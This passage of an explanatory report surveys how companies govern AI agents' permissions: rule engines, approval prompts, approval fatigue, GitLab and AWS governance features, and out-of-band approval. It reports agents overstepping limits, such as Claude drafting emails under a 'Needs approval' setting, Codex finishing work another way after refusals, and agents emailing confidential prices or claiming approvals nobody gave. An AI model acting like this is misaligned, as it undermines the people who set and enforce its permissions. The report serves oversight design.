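The comparison also favours the rule engine, since the engine's own rules define a violation. The engine counts an action as unapproved if the released data contains no approval, although a supervisor may have given one. And a plan that suggests restoring a machine could still be useful to an analyst who can then ask for approval. SOCpilot has another setting that marks such actions for approval instead of deleting them, which seems better for an assistant that only makes suggestions.

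Including the policy in the prompt made Claude's plans worse. Barbieri and colleagues don't establish why, and the effect would have been hard to predict from reading the policy. A company that relies on prompt instructions should therefore test them on the exact model it uses.

### Rules first, then review

Instead of choosing between rules and judgement, a company can let the rules decide the clear cases and send the others to somebody who can judge them. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, describe a rule engine with three outcomes:

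| Outcome | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Any matching rule forbids the action | Sending secret data outside the company |
| Review | A rule calls for a person, required evidence is missing, or no rule matches | Putting new software into live use |
| Allow | A rule permits the action and nothing above applies | Summarising an internal document under a current policy |

Denial takes precedence over review, and review over permission, so the order in which engineers write the rules doesn't matter. An action nobody foresaw goes to a person instead of failing or being allowed unchecked. In a test on constructed cases, the engine wrongly allowed 12.8% of all cases without this fallback and none with it.

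The researchers then wrote 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law, and two people judged each one independently. They agreed on every case, allowing 80, sending 20 to review and denying 50. VeriWeave matched them on 80% of the cases, as did OPA and Cedar, two widely used rule engines given equivalent policies. In all 30 of its errors, VeriWeave sent an action to review that the people would have allowed. Gemma 4 31B, a language model, matched the people on 97.3% of the cases and sent only one allowable action to review. Neither Gemma nor VeriWeave allowed anything that the people wanted to stop.

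This is some of the best evidence for judgement, because the model avoided the extra work without making an unsafe decision. But the rules worked as intended. The researchers' draft answers had also marked those 30 cases for review, so the disagreement was about how cautious the policy should be. A more precise policy might have closed much of the gap. The scenarios also didn't include an attacker trying to manipulate the model.

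In VeriWeave, every review goes to a person. A company could have a checking model look at the queue first. The rules sent 50 of the 150 cases to review. Gemma's answers would have released at least 29 of the 30 harmless ones and kept all 20 that needed a person, leaving employees at most 21 cases to read instead of 50. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues did not test this combination, and 20 cases are too few to show that it is safe. Even with no mistakes in 20, the true rate of wrong releases could be as high as 14%.

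The model is safer if it answers a narrow question instead of deciding the whole case. For the customer whose doctor has told her not to fly, fixed checks can first confirm that the booking is hers, that she has insurance and that she hasn't flown any part of the trip. The checking model then reads only her messages and reports whether they give a medical reason, quoting the sentence it relied on. If the answer is yes, a rule allows the cancellation. If the answer is uncertain, an employee reads the sentence. Her messages can't get somebody else's flight cancelled, because the model doesn't decide whose booking it is.

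If the checker crashes, PolicyGuide lets the agent continue, as the hand-written airline gates did. For a cancellation or a refund, the software should instead hold the call and send it to an employee.

The review queue should shrink over time. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend reducing needless reviews by writing more specific rules and collecting better evidence, without loosening denials or the fallback for unknown actions. If employees keep allowing the same harmless action, a new rule can permit it without a model.

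## Who sets the rules: users, administrators and current products

Someone has to write that new rule, and until it exists, someone has to read the queued requests. A company that takes a decision away from the model gives it to one of these people, who may not decide any better. An administrator can put a limit on the wrong tool, and a tired employee can approve forty requests without reading them.

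Most of the evidence comes from people who supervise their own agents, such as programmers. It applies only partly to the shop, because a supervisor who approves other people's refunds has different habits and incentives.

### What users can choose

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions, including Progent and FORGE, with five commercial agents. For each proposal, they recorded how the user states a rule, how the system translates it, and how the system enforces it. They couldn't read the commercial agents' code, so they tested those agents by hand in May and June 2026. They gave an agent access to a test Gmail account or a folder, asked it to do the same tasks under every available setting, then withdrew access and tried again.

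The commercial agents mostly made users choose between frequent prompts and decisions they couldn't control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and users couldn't approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and used Gmail freely. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had an optional model that reviewed actions for the user. It was off by default and, once turned on, applied to every tool in the session.

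Anthropic's Claude chatbot had three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", it sometimes created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the call as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unsent draft does little harm, but the user had chosen to be asked first, and the only stricter setting blocked the tool completely. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, users couldn't use the app to withdraw an old session's access to a folder. Anthropic may have changed any of this since.

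In theory, the 21 proposals do better than the commercial agents. Twelve spare users most of the work of writing rules, eleven give the rules a formal basis, and twelve enforce them without relying on a model's judgement, but none does all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, which most of the commercial agents allow. Michael and Roesner also found no proposal with a proof that its enforcement code is correct. LeanGuard has such a proof, but it isn't among the 21 and enforces a company's policy instead of each user's preferences.

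A company can't leave every decision to users' preferences. Michael and Roesner note that a customer service agent serves people with conflicting goals and must not let any one of them determine its permissions. The shop's customers could reasonably choose whether the assistant may read their old orders, but they shouldn't control whether it checks who owns an order.

### How programmers answer permission requests

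Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, then surveyed 115 to see how common the interviewees' habits were. In the survey, 107 people answered the questions about permissions. The participants were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the figures probably overstate good practice.

In the survey, 73.0% of respondents believed they fully understood what their agent does, but almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none. They could follow what they saw, such as changed files and logs, but were less sure how the agent decided when to ask for permission or what happened to their data.

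Their decisions were mostly sensible:

| Circumstance | Survey response |
|---|---|
| The agent only wants to read | 98.1% are more willing to agree |
| The agent works in an isolated environment | 82.2% are more willing |
| The request doesn't fit the task | 67.3% are less willing |
| The agent wants sensitive data | 61.7% would never agree |
| The agent wants full administrator rights | 56.1% would never agree |

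An administrator could turn four of these five into fixed rules. The exception is whether a request fits the task, because that depends on what the person wanted.

The bigger problem is that many respondents don't read requests carefully. Only 47.7% said they do, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. This is the approval fatigue Silverlock warned about. One interviewee said there was no way to go through all the requests, and another described shipping code unread because it was due in three hours.

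Salerno and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figure that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove approval fatigue, since most requests may deserve approval. It is also poor evidence of what users want. Salerno and colleagues warn against software that learns from repeated approvals, because people may have clicked out of habit or to meet a deadline.

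Refusals can also be ambiguous, because a person who refuses a command may object to that command or to the whole approach. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and finished the job another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether Codex had respected what they meant. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish the two kinds of refusal. In the shop, a supervisor who refuses a refund because the parcel came back empty presumably doesn't want the assistant to offer store credit instead. The approval screen should let the supervisor refuse all payments on order 8812, and the gate should store that refusal with the order.

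### Rules that users write in advance

People who are tired of permission prompts could set rules in advance instead. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment that tested this, with discouraging results. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, which Yan calls overreach.

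One group of 34 people approved or denied every action themselves. For another 44, a model allowed eight of the necessary actions and left the other ten actions, including all the overreaching ones, to the participant. The remaining 35 first set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked 39.6% of overreach, compared with 59.6% for those who decided every action and 53.9% for those with the model. After adjustment, the rule writers were 20.1 percentage points behind those who decided every action, with a plausible range of 8 to 32, and 14.5 points behind those with the model. The 14.5-point gap was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons, which Salerno and colleagues' summary doesn't mention.

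The rules blocked few overreach actions because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Under those rules, they were asked about 199 overreach actions and approved 133. Another 15 overreach actions ran automatically under "allow", and "never" blocked 31. The table shows how often participants approved five of the seven actions when prompted.

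| Overreach action | Decided every action | Had a model screen first | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |

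The last column leaves out the most cautious people, since anyone who had chosen "never" saw no prompt. But the overall blocking rates include everyone, and the rule writers still did worst. The experiment can't show why they approved more. Perhaps they felt their rules made further checking unnecessary.

Both actions in the private information category were overreach, so choosing "never" would not have blocked anything legitimate, but only 10 of the 35 chose it. The others could not have known this when they wrote the rule, and keeping their options open was reasonable.

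The result calls for caution, partly because the session took about eleven minutes and involved no real money. Overreach here means going beyond the assigned task, which isn't always harmful. A traveller might be glad of the call to the airport, for example. Yan also assigned all of the last recruits to the rule-writing group instead of randomizing them. In the original randomized sample, the gap between rule-writing and per-action approval was slightly larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of those participants had written rules.

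The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but didn't reliably save time, because writing them took a while. All three groups reported feeling similarly in control, so a company can't judge its approval system by whether employees feel in control of it.

Someone also has to decide which tools a rule such as "never delete" covers. Yan had a model classify 120 tools based on their names and descriptions, then simulated "never" rules. The rules didn't block 14% of the tools they should have, and Yan concludes that the classification isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. A company with forty tools can have an engineer classify them by hand in an afternoon.

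### What administrators can fix in GitLab and AgentCore

In a company, an administrator can set the rules for everyone. GitLab, whose software stores and tests companies' code, added this for its AI agents as a beta in version 19.1, which GitLab (2026) released on 18 June. Before that, GitLab explains, an agent approved for a project could use any of its tools, including destructive ones. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes three modes:

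- **Always Allow:** the tool runs without a prompt.
- **Always Ask:** the user sees a description of the action and approves or rejects it.
- **Always Deny:** the agent can't see or use the tool.

By default, the agent needs approval to use tools that write or delete, but not tools that only read. The owner of a group of projects sets the rules. A project's maintainer, who is closer to the work, can make them stricter but not looser, which is a good arrangement. If the software can't determine which rules apply, the agent is supposed to get no tools.

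However, each mode applies to a whole tool, so a rule can't allow small changes but require approval for large ones. An agent that edits files all day would produce many approval prompts under the default mode.

The rules also didn't apply everywhere. According to the June documentation, they covered automated workflows, but according to the July copy, GitLab doesn't enforce them for workflows on the machines that automatically build and test code. According to GitLab's public bug report *Governance tool rules (Ai::ToolRule) are not applied to Duo Agent Platform*, administrators' rules also had no effect on approvals in sessions started from the command line or a newer chat in the code editor, even when an administrator had chosen and saved the right setting. GitLab wrote a fix, but the switch that enables it was still off by default in August, according to GitLab's *duo_workflow_local_tool_governance*.

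AWS offers finer control in AgentCore Policy, part of its service for running agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the product left preview on 3 March. A customer sends its agents' tool calls through a gateway, which checks each one against rules kept outside the agent's code, so security and compliance staff can change a rule without changing the agent. According to AWS's documentation in July, the rules can specify the exact conditions for a call, so the shop could allow refunds of up to $100 and refuse larger ones. AWS News' *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* (2026), a summary of an AWS blog post, reports that the gateway blocks everything by default.

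Staff can write the rules in Cedar, one of the rule engines in the VeriWeave comparison, or in ordinary language that AWS converts to Cedar. Automated analysis then checks the rules for logical errors, conflicts and redundancy. It catches a rule that can never apply, but not a mistyped limit.

An AgentCore rule can also depend on a judgement, even though it looks like a fixed check. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes rules that allow or deny a call by comparing a score from 0 to 1, from AWS's Guardrails service, with a fixed threshold. Because the score is an estimate, an administrator should test such a rule as thoroughly as they would test a checking model.

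### Keeping the approval out of the agent's reach

Limits and prompts help little if the agent can supply the approval itself. *Context Kubernetes* (Mouzouni, 2026) sets three conditions for approving high-stakes actions. The approval must travel through a channel outside the agent's environment, the agent must be unable to read from or write to that channel, and the approver must prove their identity separately, for example with a fingerprint. The passkey tap in Vuppala's access design would be one way to do this.

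Mouzouni compared these conditions with the published documentation of four enterprise platforms in April 2026:

| Platform | How a person approves | Outside channel | Agent can't read or write to it | Separate proof of identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | By email, with the answer returning to the agent's workflow | Partly | No | No |
| Salesforce Agentforce | In the same conversation | No | No | No |
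| AWS Bedrock | In the same session as the agent | No | No | No |
| Google Vertex AI | In the same session, with the confirmed call added to the model's prompt | No | No | No |

None of the platforms met all three criteria. Mouzouni rates AgentCore Policy best at keeping rules away from the agent, but it only allows or denies a call and doesn't send the request to an approver.

The second condition seems too strict, because the agent has to read the approver's answer to tell the customer. It only mustn't be able to write an approval. A buyer mainly needs to know whether the tool checks the approver's own record or accepts the agent's claim of approval. The documentation may not cover this, and these products change quickly, so the buyer should test the current version by having the agent claim an approval that nobody gave.

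Strict approval also inconveniences users, which Mouzouni's experiments don't measure. In five invented attacks, ordinary role-based permissions stopped four and Mouzouni's system stopped all five. The attack that only Mouzouni's system stopped was an agent emailing confidential prices. It did so by requiring strong approval for the email tool, whatever the message contained. A salesperson whose agent sends forty emails a day would therefore have to authenticate forty times, even for harmless messages such as a lunch invitation to a client.

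### Who answers for a wrong rule

If the shop's assistant wrongly sends a $900 refund, the head of customer service may have set the limit too high. Or the limit may have been right but an engineer translated it badly, as with the airline baggage gate that was wrong 40 times out of 42. Or the software may have ignored a correct rule, as at GitLab. Different people are responsible for these failures, and an administrator who can change a setting isn't necessarily the best judge of what it should be. The company should therefore store three names with each rule: the person who decided the policy, the engineer who checked the translation, and the person responsible for testing that the software enforces it.

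Blaming whoever pressed "approve" is often unfair. Yan's participants who decided every action spent about eight seconds on each one. An employee who has eight seconds and sees only a tool's name can't take responsibility for much. But if the screen showed that the parcel had come back empty and the supervisor approved the refund anyway, the supervisor should answer for it.

New rules should be tested before they are enforced. AgentCore has a log-only mode, which records what a rule would have refused without refusing it, and AWS's *API GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* advises using this mode first. The shop could test a new refund limit in this mode for two weeks and have customer service review the refunds it would have refused. The old limit should stay in force during the test because the new one doesn't block anything yet. The log also can't show what the agent would do after a refusal.

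Once enforcement is switched on, a tester should try a forbidden action from every place where employees can start the agent. GitLab's bug affected sessions in the editor and on the command line but not in the browser, so a test in the browser alone would have missed it.

Even a correction can disrupt work. GitLab warns that when it turns on its fix, every tool that does more than read will require approval unless a rule allows it. Unattended sessions will stop at the first approval prompt. A company should announce such a change and try it with one team first. The company can let several people tighten a rule in an emergency but require the policy's owner to loosen one.

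Records of past approvals can help the owner decide. Yan suggests that after repeated approvals for the same recipient, the software could offer a narrow "allow" rule for that recipient and keep asking about new ones. This fits with Salerno and colleagues' warning as long as a person properly considers the proposed rule. If it appears as one more prompt when the user is busy, they will probably accept it like the others.

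### Approvals worth asking for

An approval is useful when the approver knows something relevant that the software has no record of. The software can already check whether order 8812 belongs to the customer, so nobody should have to confirm it. But it may have no record that the warehouse has just phoned about an empty parcel. Similarly, the owner of the Acme dashboard may know that Emily's project ended last week.

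Suppose one in fifty refund requests is fraudulent and each fraud would cost the shop $120. A supervisor who recognises 80% of the frauds saves an average of $1.92 per request (0.02 × 0.8 × $120), which is probably enough to pay for half a minute of their time. If the screen shows only an order number and an amount that the gate has already checked, the supervisor recognises none of the frauds and the approval saves nothing. The approval also saves nothing if the screen shows useful information but the supervisor is too tired to read it.

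A company can improve approvals by giving the approver more relevant information and by asking for approval less often. For a refund, that information might include the customer's explanation, the condition of the returned goods, and whether the shop can still recover the money. Salerno and colleagues recommend stating in every prompt whether the action can be reversed. For actions that are easy to undo, Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the work continues unless the user has cancelled it. This would suit a calendar change but not a payment.

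The shop could occasionally insert a test request that supervisors ought to refuse, such as a refund for a parcel marked as empty, to check whether they are reading the requests. If supervisors approve most of the tests, the approvals give the shop very little protection, and it should cut the number of requests or replace some of them with a rule. If they refuse the tests but have refused no real refund between $100 and $130 in six months, the shop can probably raise the ceiling to $130.
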